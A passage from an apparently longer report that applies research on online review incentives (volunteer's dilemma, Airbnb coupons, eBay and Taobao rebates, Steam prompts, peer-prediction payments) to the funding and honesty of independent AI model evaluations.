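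To find that probability, let *q* be the chance that any one person does not volunteer. Volunteering yields *b* − *c* for certain. Waiting yields *b* unless all the other *N* − 1 people also wait, so it is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)) on average. Setting these equal gives *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that all *N* people wait is *q*^*N*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

| Number of people | Nobody acts, if *c*/*b* = 0.1 | Nobody acts, if *c*/*b* = 0.8 | Each person's chance of volunteering, if *c*/*b* = 0.8 |
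|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.2% |

Adding people makes failure more likely, because each person becomes less willing to act and the extra numbers don't make up for it. But the chance of failure never rises above *c*/*b*. If the job is a small burden compared with its benefit, somebody will probably do it even in a large group. If the burden is 80% of what each person would gain, the group will probably fail at any size.

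*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that larger groups still fail more often when only one of the volunteers has to do the work, so people don't hold back only because they might end up duplicating each other's work. This result depends on people being unable to communicate. Diekmann found that the game has a definite rational solution only if the players can talk freely. A handful of evaluators who know each other could agree on who will test which model much more easily than thousands of strangers could.

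The incentive to test is weaker in the invented AI evaluation from the start of this section than in the volunteer's dilemma. The team would gain $20,000 from a test that costs $200,000, so it wouldn't run the test even if it knew nobody else would. The dilemma applies to organisations that would find a test worthwhile on their own, such as a bank that would spend $200,000 to avoid a $250,000 mistake. For that bank, *c*/*b* is 0.8. If ten such banks behaved like Diekmann's players, there would be a 78% chance that none of them paid for the test.

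People only partly behave as Diekmann's model predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, ran the game in a laboratory with groups of different sizes. As predicted, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But contrary to the prediction, groups in which nobody volunteered became rarer as group size grew. Goeree and colleagues can explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices. If each person has a small chance of volunteering for reasons outside the model, someone in a large group probably will.

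Some of those reasons are systematic. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) looked for people who want to be the one who helps. They gave $10 to all but one member of a group. Anyone with the money could volunteer to give up a small sum so that the member without it would end up with as much as the helper. Only the first volunteer would pay, so someone who only wanted that member to get the money would do best to wait until the last moment. The researchers classified people who volunteered at the first possible moment as "let-me-do-it" types. They also tallied those who refused even when nobody else could help.

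| | Wanted to be the one who helped | Refused even when nobody else could help |
|---|---|---|
| $1, anonymous | 22% | 21% |
| $1, helper named in front of the group | 36% | 17% |
| $4, anonymous | 15% | 40% |
| $4, helper named in front of the group | 19% | 42% |

Bergstrom and colleagues think such people explain how Wikipedia, the Linux operating system and blood banks survive on volunteers. A project that needs only one helper at a time can rely on a minority who like helping. But raising the cost of helping by $3 roughly doubled the refusals. Public recognition also seemed to matter less at the higher cost, where its effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

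### How many people review, and why

On eBay, buyers rate most of their purchases. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, followed about 141,000 sellers who joined the site in March 2011. Over the next year, buyers left feedback on 62% of the sellers' 3.4 million transactions, close to the 65% of Airbnb stays that guests reviewed. Diekmann, Jann and colleagues (2014), in *Reputation Formation and the Evolution of Cooperation in Anonymous Online Markets*, also found high participation in about 350,000 online auctions of mobile phones and DVDs. *Trust and Reputation in the Digital World* (2017), a slide deck that draws on the study, gives rates of 82% for phones and 90% for DVDs.

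The missing third of eBay's ratings does surprisingly little harm. In simulations by Hui and colleagues, 25 transactions, which would produce about 17 ratings, were enough to tell a good seller from a bad one more than 95% of the time. But those simulations assume that a seller's quality never changes. If it does, the old ratings in effect describe a different seller, and buyers have to start learning again.

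An average rate can also hide items that hardly anyone rates. Chen, Harper and colleagues (2009) report that more than 22% of the films on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, had fewer than 40 ratings, too few to predict accurately who would like them. Participation was lower still at Xerox, where contributing required expertise. Its 20,000 service engineers could share repair tips through a company system. Many downloaded tips, but only an estimated 20% had ever submitted one that passed validation. That figure may overstate the problem, since a good repair tip is a best-shot good and the other engineers may have had nothing to add.

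People who do review have several motives:

- **Reciprocity.** Some buyers want to reward a seller who treated them well. In the auctions, buyers and sellers rated each other, so a buyer who rated first might have been angling for a good rating in return. But many buyers rated after the seller had already done so, when they had nothing more to gain. Diekmann, Jann and colleagues attribute the high participation largely to this kind of reciprocity and to altruism.

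- **Punishment.** Reciprocity also works in reverse. Arbel (2019), in *Reputation Failure*, argues that spite and gratitude both move people to review, which is why very good and very bad experiences are over-represented. Lafky (2014), in *Why do people rate?*, used an artificial market to separate buyers' concern for later buyers from their feelings about the seller. He found that the cost of leaving a rating also had a major influence.

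- **Being useful.** Hui and colleagues found that buyers were slightly less likely to rate a seller who already had a long record. When another buyer gave a seller a negative rating by mistake, the chance that later buyers would leave a rating rose by about four percentage points. Both results fit the idea that people review more when their review would tell others something new.

- **Enjoyment.** Harper, Li and colleagues, in *An Economic Model of User Rating in an Online Recommender System* (2005), surveyed 357 MovieLens users and compared their answers with their behaviour. Those who seemed to enjoy rating films rated more of them, and those who found it costly rated fewer. Users who scored higher on altruism, if anything, rated slightly fewer. Harper and colleagues had expected that showing users how much they helped others would be an especially good way to get more ratings, but came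 to think that making rating more fun might work better. Their sample consisted mostly of enthusiasts, so it says little about occasional users.

- **Self-image and recognition.** In the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, 22% of people wanted to be the helper at a cost of $1 even though nobody would ever know. Presumably they liked to think of themselves as helpful. The share rose to 36% when the group would learn who had paid.

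Better service could be a more tangible reward for reviewing. *Giving Gossips Their Due* (Gazzale, 2009) presents a theoretical model in which a buyer known to report on sellers can get better service from them, because they expect others to hear about it. Sellers in the model see only whether a buyer reports, not what the reports contain. AI developers, however, can read an evaluator's past reports before deciding whether to grant access, so the same incentive could reward favourable reports instead of honest ones.

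### A prediction for AI evaluation reports

Some of these motives should also apply to AI evaluators. People who enjoy puzzles may like looking for ways around a model's safeguards, and researchers value recognition. Evaluators who want to be useful could even prefer to retest a system just after it changes, when a new result would be most informative, but only if they know about the change. The first team to find something probably gets more recognition than a team that checks whether it is still true.

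Those motives produce reviews on eBay because a review there takes a few minutes. Nothing in this evidence suggests that anyone would spend hundreds of thousands of dollars for the same reasons. These incentives therefore predict that **a larger pool of possible evaluators does not by itself produce an evaluation**.

This prediction needs qualifying, because the experiments suggest that larger groups do better at tasks that require little of the volunteer. If a share *s* of the pool will do a job no matter what the others do, the chance that a pool of *N* people contains no such person is (1 − *s*)^*N*. With *s* at 15%, the lowest share in the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, that chance is about 20% for ten people and less than 1% for thirty. But if only one person in a thousand is willing and able to do the job, a pool of thirty will lack such a person 97% of the time, and if nobody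 is, adding people makes no difference.

For AI evaluation, *s* depends on the cost of the test and on who has the skill and access to run it. As more people use AI models, they should run many more of the tests that anyone can run from an ordinary account. The number of expensive specialist tests should hardly rise unless some new users bring money, expertise or access. Repeat evaluations should be scarcer than first ones, because each new version of a model requires someone to volunteer again.

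## Which incentives bring in more reviews, and are the extra reviews useful?

In the terms of the last section, a platform gets an extra review by raising *b*, the reviewer's benefit, or by lowering *c*, the effort of writing. Platforms have tried money, reminders, awards and comparisons with other users, and nearly all of these bring in more reviews. It is much less clear whether later buyers choose better as a result, partly because few researchers have checked.

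### Airbnb's coupon

Airbnb's coupon experiment is one of the few that tested whether the extra reviews were useful. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2023) examines why the coupons had only the modest effect on bookings described earlier, and whether guests ended up in better places.

The experiment ran from April 2014 to May 2016 and covered about 655,000 listings that had taken a booking but had no reviews. If a guest hadn't written a review within eight or nine days of checking out, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the reminder offered a $25 coupon in return for a review. The coupon was valid for a year on a stay costing at least $75.

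Of these guests, 24.19% wrote a review with the plain reminder and 37.05% with the coupon, an increase of 53%. About two-thirds of the people who earned a coupon would therefore have written a review anyway. The coupon group also gave slightly lower ratings, averaging 4.41 stars instead of 4.48. Fradkin and Holtz guess that the programme cost Airbnb about $250,000, or about $6 for each extra review.

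The coupons brought Airbnb some 42,000 extra reviews from people who would not otherwise have left one. But the listings in the coupon group didn't sell measurably more nights or earn measurably more money, and their later guests may have been slightly worse off. Those guests booked an average of 5.51 nights on Airbnb in the year after their stay, compared with 5.59 for guests at the other listings. Fradkin and Holtz take this as a sign of worse matches, since people who enjoy a stay are more likely to book on Airbnb again. The difference is tiny and complaints didn't rise, but there is no sign of the improvement Airbnb was hoping for.

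The main reason is probably that most of these listings were about to get a review anyway. Nearly half had taken more than one booking before the guest in question checked out, and each booking was another chance of a review. The median listing in the coupon group got its first review only six days sooner than the median in the other group. By August 2016, 78.4% of the coupon group had at least one review, compared with 72.8% of the other group, so the gap had shrunk from almost 13 percentage points to 5.6.

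Airbnb also hid much of the information in the extra reviews. It showed no stars until a listing had three ratings, so later guests saw a harsh first rating only as part of a rounded average with at least two others. A flat can take only one booking a night, so extra attention doesn't help a host on nights that are already full.

The coupon reviews may also have been less accurate, even though they were harsher. When a listing's first guest in the experiment gave it five stars, its later ratings were about 0.02 stars lower if that guest had been in the coupon group. Ratings could be both harsher and more inflated if the coupon draws in guests who had mediocre stays and politely add a star. Their ratings would lower the average but still overstate how good the stays were.

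Fradkin and Holtz advise caution about this comparison because it covers only stays that guests reviewed, and the coupon attracted reviews from guests on cheaper and shorter trips. The guests with the most to report, those who had complained to Airbnb during their stay, were less likely than others to write a review even when offered $25.

In a blog post also called *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin points out that he and Holtz might have concluded that the coupon was a great success if they had looked only at the reviews. He thinks this is part of why review systems have improved so little in twenty years. A company can count new reviews within days, but it may take a year or more to find out whether they helped anyone.

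Other researchers have found that early reviews can matter a lot. Fradkin and Holtz cite an experiment in an online labour market by the economist Amanda Pallais, who hired new workers and left feedback on them. Demand for those workers rose substantially. The result may differ from Airbnb's because many of the workers couldn't get hired without a review or get a review without being hired. Airbnb's coupon couldn't help a listing in that position, since it went only to guests who had already stayed. Fradkin and Holtz suggest that a platform could hire "mystery shoppers" to try such listings. Their work would be much closer to a specialist AI evaluator's, because the platform would be paying for the stay as well as the write-up.

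### When the seller pays

Sellers have a reason of their own to pay for reviews, which is that they want good ones. Cabral and Li (2012), in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, tested what happens when they do. They opened two eBay accounts and sold identical USB drives, mostly for around $4. Some of the listings promised $1 or $2 to any buyer who left honest feedback. Cabral and Li sent some drives as soon as the buyer paid and deliberately sent others two weeks late. (Complaints about the late drives eventually put one of the accounts out of action.)

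When the drives went out promptly, 76% of buyers left feedback without a rebate offer, 79% when offered $1 and 93% when offered $2. All of this feedback was positive, so only the late drives could show whether the money made buyers rate more generously. Without a rebate offer, five of the 12 buyers who left feedback on a late drive gave a neutral or negative rating. When offered $2, only one of 11 did.

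With numbers this small, the gap between five in twelve and one in eleven could easily be chance. But the later journal version of *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* also reports that rebates significantly reduced the likelihood of negative feedback after slow shipping, while barely affecting how many buyers left feedback. The most likely explanation is reciprocity, with buyers feeling awkward about criticizing a seller who has just given them $2. The rebates didn't lead people to bid more, either.

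On Taobao, a huge Chinese marketplace, paying for reviews seems to have worked much better. In March 2012 Taobao began letting sellers offer a small cash or coupon reward for feedback on a particular item. Sellers had to deposit the money with Taobao in advance. A machine-learning system decided which buyers had earned it, based on how long their comments were and whether the comments covered the item's main features, regardless of whether they were positive or negative.

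*Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (Li, Tadelis and Zhou, 2016) covers nearly seven million purchases from 12,857 Taobao sellers over six months. When the same seller sold the same item, sales were about 29% higher in months with a reward for reviews than in months without one (36% in the 2020 journal version). Buyers also wrote longer comments. The share of positive ratings fell very slightly, so there is no sign that sellers were buying praise.

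A rise of a third is surprisingly large for an average cash reward of about 23 US cents. Li and colleagues argue that buyers learned something from the offer itself. A seller with shoddy goods would be foolish to pay customers to describe them in detail, so a seller who offers to pay is probably confident in the goods. If this is right, the reward can help even before anyone writes a review.

Two results support this explanation. First, the number of ratings without any comment also rose, by about 14%. Taobao paid only for informative comments, so those buyers couldn't have been after the reward, and something else must have drawn them to the item. Second, sales rose about six times as much for phones and jeans as for memory cards, and buyers have more to worry about with an expensive phone or jeans that may not fit than with a standard memory card.

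But Taobao's rewards were not assigned at random. A seller who started offering a reward in October may also have posted better photographs that month, which Li and colleagues could not observe. They found that sellers were more likely to offer a reward on an item while their own rating was still low. The journal version adds that sellers favoured high-quality products without established feedback, so they seem to have spent their money where reviews were missing.

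The eBay and Taobao studies differ in too many ways to show exactly why their results differ. A plausible explanation is that Taobao held the money and judged the comments, so buyers had less reason to feel they owed the seller a favour. By the same logic, if an AI developer paid for outside tests of its own models, readers could infer something about the developer's confidence from the payment only if the evaluator got paid whatever the result and the developer couldn't stop its publication.

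### What other people are doing

Telling people how much others contribute costs almost nothing and can greatly change how much they contribute themselves. In June 2005 the researchers who ran MovieLens, a film recommendation site, sent personal newsletters to 398 volunteers. Some of the newsletters told users how many films they had rated and how this compared with the median for people who had joined at about the same time. Of these users, those below the median rated 530% more films over the next month than in the month before, while those above it rated 62% fewer.

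Low raters rated more after seeing the comparison, even relative to similar users whose newsletters didn't include one. High raters rated less, but the difference between them and similar users who saw no comparison was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of their decline would have happened anyway, because people who have had an unusually busy month tend to have a quieter one next. The study therefore doesn't clearly show that the comparison risks discouraging a site's best contributors.

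The newsletters also affected what people contributed. Another group learned how much they benefited from MovieLens compared with other users. Those who benefited more than average responded mainly with work that helped others, such as rating rare films or correcting the database. This may be the more useful result, because platforms often need a particular contribution much more than another of the usual kind.

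All 398 people had agreed to take part in a study and were already keener than the average user, so the experiment can't show that a newsletter would bring back people who had lost interest. It also tracked the participants for only a month.

The effect of awards may last longer. The economist Jana Gallus gave purely symbolic awards to randomly chosen newcomers on the German-language Wikipedia, and recipients were more likely to keep editing over the following four quarters. The effect of badges on question-and-answer sites seems to fade faster. On Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, users do more of the activity that earns a badge as they get close to it, then do less once they have it. A platform that wants people to return repeatedly to the same task would have to keep adding new badges.

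*Stimulating Online Reviews by Combining Financial Incentives and Social Norms* (Burtch, Hong and colleagues, 2018) compared money with social information in two randomized experiments, one with an online clothing retailer in China and one on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Some participants were offered a small payment for a review, some learned how many other people had written one, and some got both.

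Payment did more to increase the number of reviews, and social information did more to increase their length. Using both worked best. In the experiment with the retailer, this nearly tripled the number of customers who wrote a review, and the reviews were about 50% longer. Length is only a rough guide to usefulness, since a long review can be mostly padding.

### When payment displaces goodwill

Burtch and colleagues describe two possible reasons why payment would produce short reviews. The offer may change how people think about the task, so that someone who was going to write a review to be helpful starts to see it as a job and does just enough to get paid. Or the offer may attract different people, who care more about the money and never had much interest in helping.

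If payment only attracts new people who write short reviews, the platform keeps its old reviews and gains some extra ones. But if payment changes how existing reviewers think, it can make their reviews worse, and their old attitude may not return when the payments stop. Burtch and colleagues found some evidence of both effects but couldn't confidently separate them.

The wider evidence is mixed too. When the American retailer Best Buy began giving customers points worth about 50 cents for each review, they wrote more reviews, but the average review got shorter, according to research that Burtch and colleagues cite. *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform* finds that reviews on one platform became significantly more positive, compared with Amazon's, after it suddenly began paying for them. But *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* finds that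 voluntary reviews of employers differ from those that people have to write, and that fairly generous payments narrow the gap. An appeal to people's wish to help others also narrowed it and cost much less. Refereeing papers for academic journals is more like AI evaluation than reviewing a hotel is, and the evidence there is also mixed. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026) notes one experiment in which cash made referees faster without discouraging them, and another in which rewards made their work worse.

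Asking customers for reviews can reduce the number they write unprompted, even when no payment is offered. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues of hotels that joined a TripAdvisor programme for requesting reviews from guests. Those hotels got 34.3% more reviews in total but 15.5% fewer unsolicited ones. The reviews were also 16.9% shorter and tended to discuss general rather than specific topics. Presumably, some guests who would have written a detailed review unprompted wrote a brief one when asked.

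### More reviews, but a slower score

Chen and colleagues also studied whether extra reviews make a change in a product easier or harder to notice, which matters for keeping ratings current. They studied Steam, an online store for computer games. Developers keep updating games after people buy them, so a game can get better or worse while its old reviews stay up.

In October 2019 Steam began asking players to review games they had recently played. Before the change, players across the whole store wrote some 17,000 reviews a day; afterwards they wrote roughly four times as many. Chen and colleagues worked out that the request appeared after about three hours of play, so they could compare reviews by people who had played slightly more than three hours with reviews by people who had played slightly less, before and after the change. Their data covered 21.6 million reviews of 315 games.

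Just above the three-hour mark, there were 4.25 times as many reviews as just below it. The extra reviews were more positive and changed less in response to events. Chen and colleagues used reviews from the first two hours of play, which come too early for the request, to gauge players' changing mood. Before the request existed, a fall of ten percentage points in the positive share of those early reviews was associated with a fall of 7.3 points just above the three-hour mark. Afterwards, it was associated with a fall of only 1.8 points. Just below the mark, the associated fall shrank much less, from 8.1 points to 6.4.

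Some of this is arithmetic. If *R* is the share of reviews that are positive, a small percentage change in the ratio of praise to complaints moves the score in proportion to *R*(1 − *R*), which shrinks as *R* approaches 100%. If an update doubles the number of complaints about a game and praise stays the same, a score of 70% drops to about 54%, but a score of 95% drops only to about 90%. The request brought in contented players, which raised scores to a range where they move less.

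This is a problem for anyone who relies on labels with fixed boundaries, such as Steam's. Chen and colleagues built such a label and checked how often it changed when early reviews worsened. Above the three-hour mark, it changed in 42% of downturns before the request but only 12% afterwards. Below the mark, it changed in more than 40% of downturns in both periods.

Someone who analysed the whole stream of reviews could still have detected changes about as well as before, though, because there were enough added reviews to make up for each one being less informative. The label's boundaries were set for a different mix of reviews. Chen and colleagues recommend adjusting them, but none of the alternatives they tried caught more downturns without also raising more false alarms.

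These downturns were also fairly mild. Before the request was introduced, a game's score over all its reviews fell by 1.0 point when its developer publicly admitted a problem. Afterwards, it fell by 2.9 points. Players who are angry about a broken game complain whether or not anyone asks them to. Scores in early reviews barely changed after those failures, so they may not reliably reflect real changes in a game. The request may have hidden shifts in players' mood more than faults in the games.

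Steam's request made ratings more positive and Airbnb's coupon made them more negative. Chen and colleagues don't compare the two, but the results probably differ because the incentives reached different people. Someone who has played a game for three hours probably likes it, because most people who dislike a game stop sooner. Airbnb's coupon went to guests who had finished their stay but hadn't reviewed it. The effect of an incentive therefore depends a lot on who receives it, which its designer determines, often unintentionally.

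### Where payment should help AI evaluation most

Suppose a review is worth *V* to its readers, and someone would write it without payment with probability *p*. A payment that guarantees the review adds only (1 − *p*)*V*, plus whatever readers gain from having it sooner. About 73% of the Airbnb listings outside the coupon group had a review by August 2016, so an incentive that got every listing a review by then would have changed whether a listing had one for only the other 27%.

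For most tests of AI models, *p* looks far lower. Reuel and colleagues found that evaluators seldom repeat each other's tests, and when a developer moves an alias to a new version, that version starts with no independent results. Delay also matters more. A six-day delay matters little for a flat that will be there for years, but DeepSeek releases a new version about every two months, so a test that arrived six weeks late would describe the current version for only a couple of weeks.

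The experiments therefore predict that **a payment helps most where no other evaluation is coming, which is the usual case for a model version**.

Payment should also displace less goodwill when tests are expensive. If no volunteer was going to spend $200,000 on a test, paying a team to run it can't put any volunteers off. The risk is greater for cheap tests that people enjoy, such as looking for ways around a chatbot's safeguards. A token payment for those could turn a hobby into badly paid work, so public thanks or a comparison with other testers might be safer.

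These experiments can't show how much someone would have to pay for an AI evaluation. Customers got rewards of a few cents to $25 for a few minutes of writing about something they had already used. Each reward also usually covered only one review, while someone who wants a current report on an AI system would have to pay again whenever the system changed enough to matter.

A low *p* isn't enough to justify a payment, because *V* can be low too. Many AI models have no independent tests because hardly anyone uses them. Payments are probably best spent on versions that many people depend on but evaluators have lost interest in, such as an older snapshot that companies have built into their software. A funder who pays for one more standard test of a new flagship model in its first week is in much the same position as Airbnb was, since plenty of other people will test that model anyway.

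## Are voluntary ratings honest, and can honesty be rewarded?

Extra reviews help buyers only if they are reasonably accurate, and ratings can diverge from quality even when nobody means to lie. Unhappy customers may say nothing, or give five stars to avoid an argument. Economists have designed payments meant to make honesty a reviewer's best choice. These payments work in theory, but only under conditions that AI evaluators would often fail to meet.

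### Who stays silent

*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that Airbnb guests review their hosts 69% of the time and hosts review their guests 79% of the time. If the guests who don't leave reviews had the same opinions as those who do, their absence would only make the average rating slightly less precise.

In Airbnb's experiment, the coupon raised the number of reviews by about half and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41. If it didn't change the ratings of guests who would have reviewed anyway, the extra reviewers gave about 4.3 stars on average. This is a rough indication of what some guests who would otherwise not have reviewed thought. Fradkin and Holtz also attribute the lower ratings to selection, meaning that the people who choose to review differ from those who don't.

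A gap of a fifth of a star is small, and if it raises the scores of two similar flats equally, it does little harm to someone comparing them. But the guests who left no review even when offered $25 may have been even less happy.

### Fear of retaliation

Until 2014, Airbnb published each review as soon as someone submitted it. A guest who complained about a dirty bathroom therefore risked a bad review from the host in return, which later hosts would see. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) describes an experiment that Airbnb began in May 2014. For a randomly chosen group, Airbnb hid reviews until the guest and host had both submitted one or the deadline had passed. Everyone else's reviews still appeared immediately.

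Hiding the reviews led guests to write about 2% more of them and hosts about 10% more. Curiosity was part of the reason, because people could see the other side's review sooner if they wrote one themselves. Guests became 39% more likely to review within a day of the host's review, and hosts 74% more likely to review within a day of the guest's.

People also became a little more critical. Holtz and Fradkin report that reviews with negative text rose by 12% among guests and 17% among hosts. But one-star ratings from guests fell by 31%, because guests could no longer read a host's complaint and retaliate.

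These percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. The five-star share of guests' ratings fell only from 74% to 73%, so fear of retaliation probably explains little of why Airbnb's ratings are so high. Fradkin and colleagues also found no reduction in adverse selection, which here means bad hosts staying in the market because guests can't tell them from good ones.

eBay went further and took away sellers' power to retaliate. Buyers and sellers there used to rate each other publicly, and eBay said in January 2008 that sellers left retaliatory feedback eight times as often as buyers did. Some buyers seem to have waited until just before the deadline to complain, when the seller had less time to respond. From May 2008, sellers could give a buyer positive feedback or none at all. eBay's *Upcoming Changes to Feedback* (2008) gave a commercial reason as well: buyers who received negative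 feedback bought less afterwards, which hurt other sellers.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, studied whether sellers behaved better after the new rule. They couldn't tell from the public ratings, since a rise in complaints might mean either worse sellers or franker buyers. But since May 2007 buyers could also give sellers one to five stars for things like shipping speed. eBay published only the averages, so sellers couldn't tell who had given which rating. The new rule didn't affect these anonymous ratings.

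Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 eBay users and found that the anonymous ratings rose by 0.06 stars after the change, from an average of 4.71. Sellers who had been below the median improved by 0.09 stars and the others by 0.03. Sellers were no more likely to leave eBay than before, so Klein and colleagues concluded that the existing sellers were trying harder.

eBay changed the rule for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and sellers with unusually low scores tend to recover somewhat anyway. Still, this is better evidence than Airbnb's that franker ratings can improve service. The difference may be that Airbnb's hosts could still give a guest a bad review, only without knowing what the guest had written.

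### Why ratings creep upwards

Preventing retaliation doesn't stop ratings from rising over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online marketplace where employers hire freelancers. The share of freelancers who got five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years, even though the marketplace hid each side's rating until both were in. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which they could get data.

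To test whether public ratings had risen because freelancers got better, Filippas and colleagues compared those ratings with two other measures of employer satisfaction. The first was a private rating that employers gave the marketplace, which showed it to nobody else for ten months. Over those months the average private rating fell while the average public rating for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more, while almost no employers rated a freelancer well in private and badly in public.

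The second measure was the wording of employers' comments. Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on early comments to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. The later comments were warmer, but the ratings predicted from them rose much less than the actual ratings. They estimate that more than half of the rise in ratings came from employers lowering their standards. If employers also became more generous in their comments, the true share is higher.

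Their explanation is that a bad rating does more damage as bad ratings become rarer. Four stars is an ordinary result when a third of freelancers have five, but a warning when 85% do. An employer who was only mildly disappointed, and who doesn't want to ruin the freelancer's prospects or receive an angry message, then gives five stars, which makes four-star ratings even rarer.

The marketplace later tested this explanation by accident. After the ten months, it began showing employers the private ratings, averaged in batches so that freelancers generally couldn't tell which employer had given which rating. The private ratings immediately started to rise, at a pace that would have brought the average to the maximum in about seven years. The tone of the written comments hardly changed. So anonymity alone didn't keep employers candid once their ratings had consequences for the freelancer.

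### Bought and harvested ratings

Some ratings are deliberately misleading, such as those from a restaurant owner's relatives or from bribed reviewers. Even in a closed rating system, where only buyers can post reviews, a seller can pay for fake reviewers' purchases.

Sellers can also get misleading ratings from honest customers. Suppose an excellent phone charger is worth $20 to a buyer and sells for $15, while a mediocre one is worth $8 and sells for $3. Both buyers come out $5 ahead, and if they rate value for money, both may leave five stars. The next buyer sees the stars but not what earlier buyers paid, and by then the mediocre charger may cost $12.

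*Harvesting Ratings* models this tactic in a market where a newcomer of unknown quality competes with an established firm. A bad newcomer can charge as much as a good one would and disappoint its customers, or sell at a loss to collect good ratings and raise its price later. As more bad newcomers choose the second option, buyers learn less about quality from a good rating. Eventually buyers stop trusting newcomers, even those with good ratings, and good newcomers stay out of the market too.

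In the model, making reviews easier to write can also backfire. It brings in more ratings, but it makes harvesting more profitable because more of the pleased bargain-hunters leave a rating. The suggested remedy is to show the price each reviewer paid. These results depend on customers rating value for money instead of quality alone, an assumption supported by several studies cited in *Harvesting Ratings*. None of those studies measures how many sellers harvest ratings.

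### Paying for honesty

Honest weather forecasters are easy to reward because everyone later finds out whether it rained, but nobody finds out a hotel's true quality in the same way. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a method called peer prediction, which pays each reviewer according to how well their report predicts what another reviewer will say.

Suppose Dana and Eli separately test an AI system that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of their tests gives the right answer 80% of the time. If Dana's test comes out "good", there is an 80% chance that the system is good, in which case Eli's test will agree 80% of the time. There is a 20% chance that the system is bad, in which case Eli's test will wrongly come out "good" 20% of the time. Dana should therefore expect Eli to say "good" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If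 her test comes out "bad", that probability is 0.32.

Dana only has to report "good" or "bad". The payer turns her report into a forecast of 0.68 or 0.32 and gives her a score of 1 − (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if Eli says "good" and 0 if he says "bad". She gets 0.898 if they agree and 0.538 if they don't. If Eli tests the system and reports honestly, Dana does best by doing the same:

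| What Dana does | Chance that Eli agrees | Her average score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the system and reports honestly | 68% | 0.782 |
| Guesses without testing | 50% | 0.718 |
| Tests the system and reports the opposite | 32% | 0.653 |

Testing takes effort, so the payer has to pay enough for these scores to make testing worthwhile. If the test costs Dana $50,000 and raises the chance of agreement by 18 percentage points, she must earn about $278,000 more when Eli agrees than when he doesn't ($50,000 ÷ 0.18).

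This makes a large sum depend on another person's report. If Dana gets nothing when she and Eli disagree, the payer spends an average of $189,000 on $50,000 of work. The payer could reduce both amounts until Dana breaks even on average, but she would then owe about $139,000 whenever Eli disagreed, which would happen 32% of the time even if both were careful and honest. Miller and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by scoring each reviewer against several others. Extra reviewers cost little for hotel reviews, but here each additional evaluator would cost another $50,000.

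In this example, the method amounts to paying Dana for agreeing with Eli. That works only because good and bad systems are equally common and the test is equally reliable for both. In an example from Miller and colleagues, customers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A customer who has had a bad experience still expects a 54% chance that the next one will say "good", so she would do better to say "good" herself if the payer simply rewarded agreement.

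Under the squared score, she would earn 0.751 on average for an honest "bad" and 0.720 for a false "good". The false report would earn less because it would make the payer forecast a 71% chance of another "good", which she knows is too high. The same problem would arise with an AI developer that has an excellent record, because an evaluator who found a fault would expect the next evaluator to miss it.

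Peer prediction also assumes that both reviewers judged the same thing. Miller and colleagues warn that it could fail if sellers deliberately vary their quality, because one buyer's experience would no longer predict the next one's. An unannounced update to an AI system between Dana's test and Eli's could have the same effect, so they would need to test the same snapshot.

### When everyone says "good"

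Honesty is Dana's best choice only if Eli is honest. If they both always say "good" without testing anything, they always agree and each earns 0.898, more than the 0.782 they would earn for honest work. They also save $50,000 each.

Miller and colleagues point out that the payer can make the reviewers fund each other's rewards, so that they can't all collect more by colluding. Even then, Dana and Eli would gain by skipping the work. The payer could also wait until the reports are in to decide who will be compared with whom, which makes secret deals harder to arrange but doesn't stop people from saying "good" every time without one.

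Later researchers tried to reward honesty more than empty agreement. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted score highest, so someone with a minority view has no reason to hide it. In theory, the original method needs an unlimited number of participants to guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium, though others have adapted it for small groups.

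Another repair uses reviews of several products. It pays each reviewer 1 for agreement and then subtracts the rate at which the two would agree by chance, given how often each says "good" about other products. If Dana and Eli are honest, they agree 68% of the time and would agree by chance 50% of the time, so each earns 0.18 on average. If they always say "good", both rates are 100%, so they earn nothing.

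This repair fails if the reviewers have something easy to copy. Suppose Dana and Eli both repeat whatever the developer's own report says, and those reports are favourable for half of all systems. They then agree every time, when by chance they would agree only half the time, so each earns 0.5 without running a test.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this weakness is general. They were mainly interested in students grading each other's essays, who could base their grades on length or spelling without reading further. They considered payment rules that rely only on the reviewers' reports and don't require the payer to know in advance how often reviewers agree. For every such rule, there are situations in which all the reviewers would be better off using an easy clue than doing the work.

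To prove this, suppose reviewers agree on some clue, such as an essay's length, exactly as often as they would agree after reading the essay carefully. Payment depends only on their reports, so they are paid the same in both cases. Reading the essay takes more effort than looking at its length, so everyone prefers to use the length.

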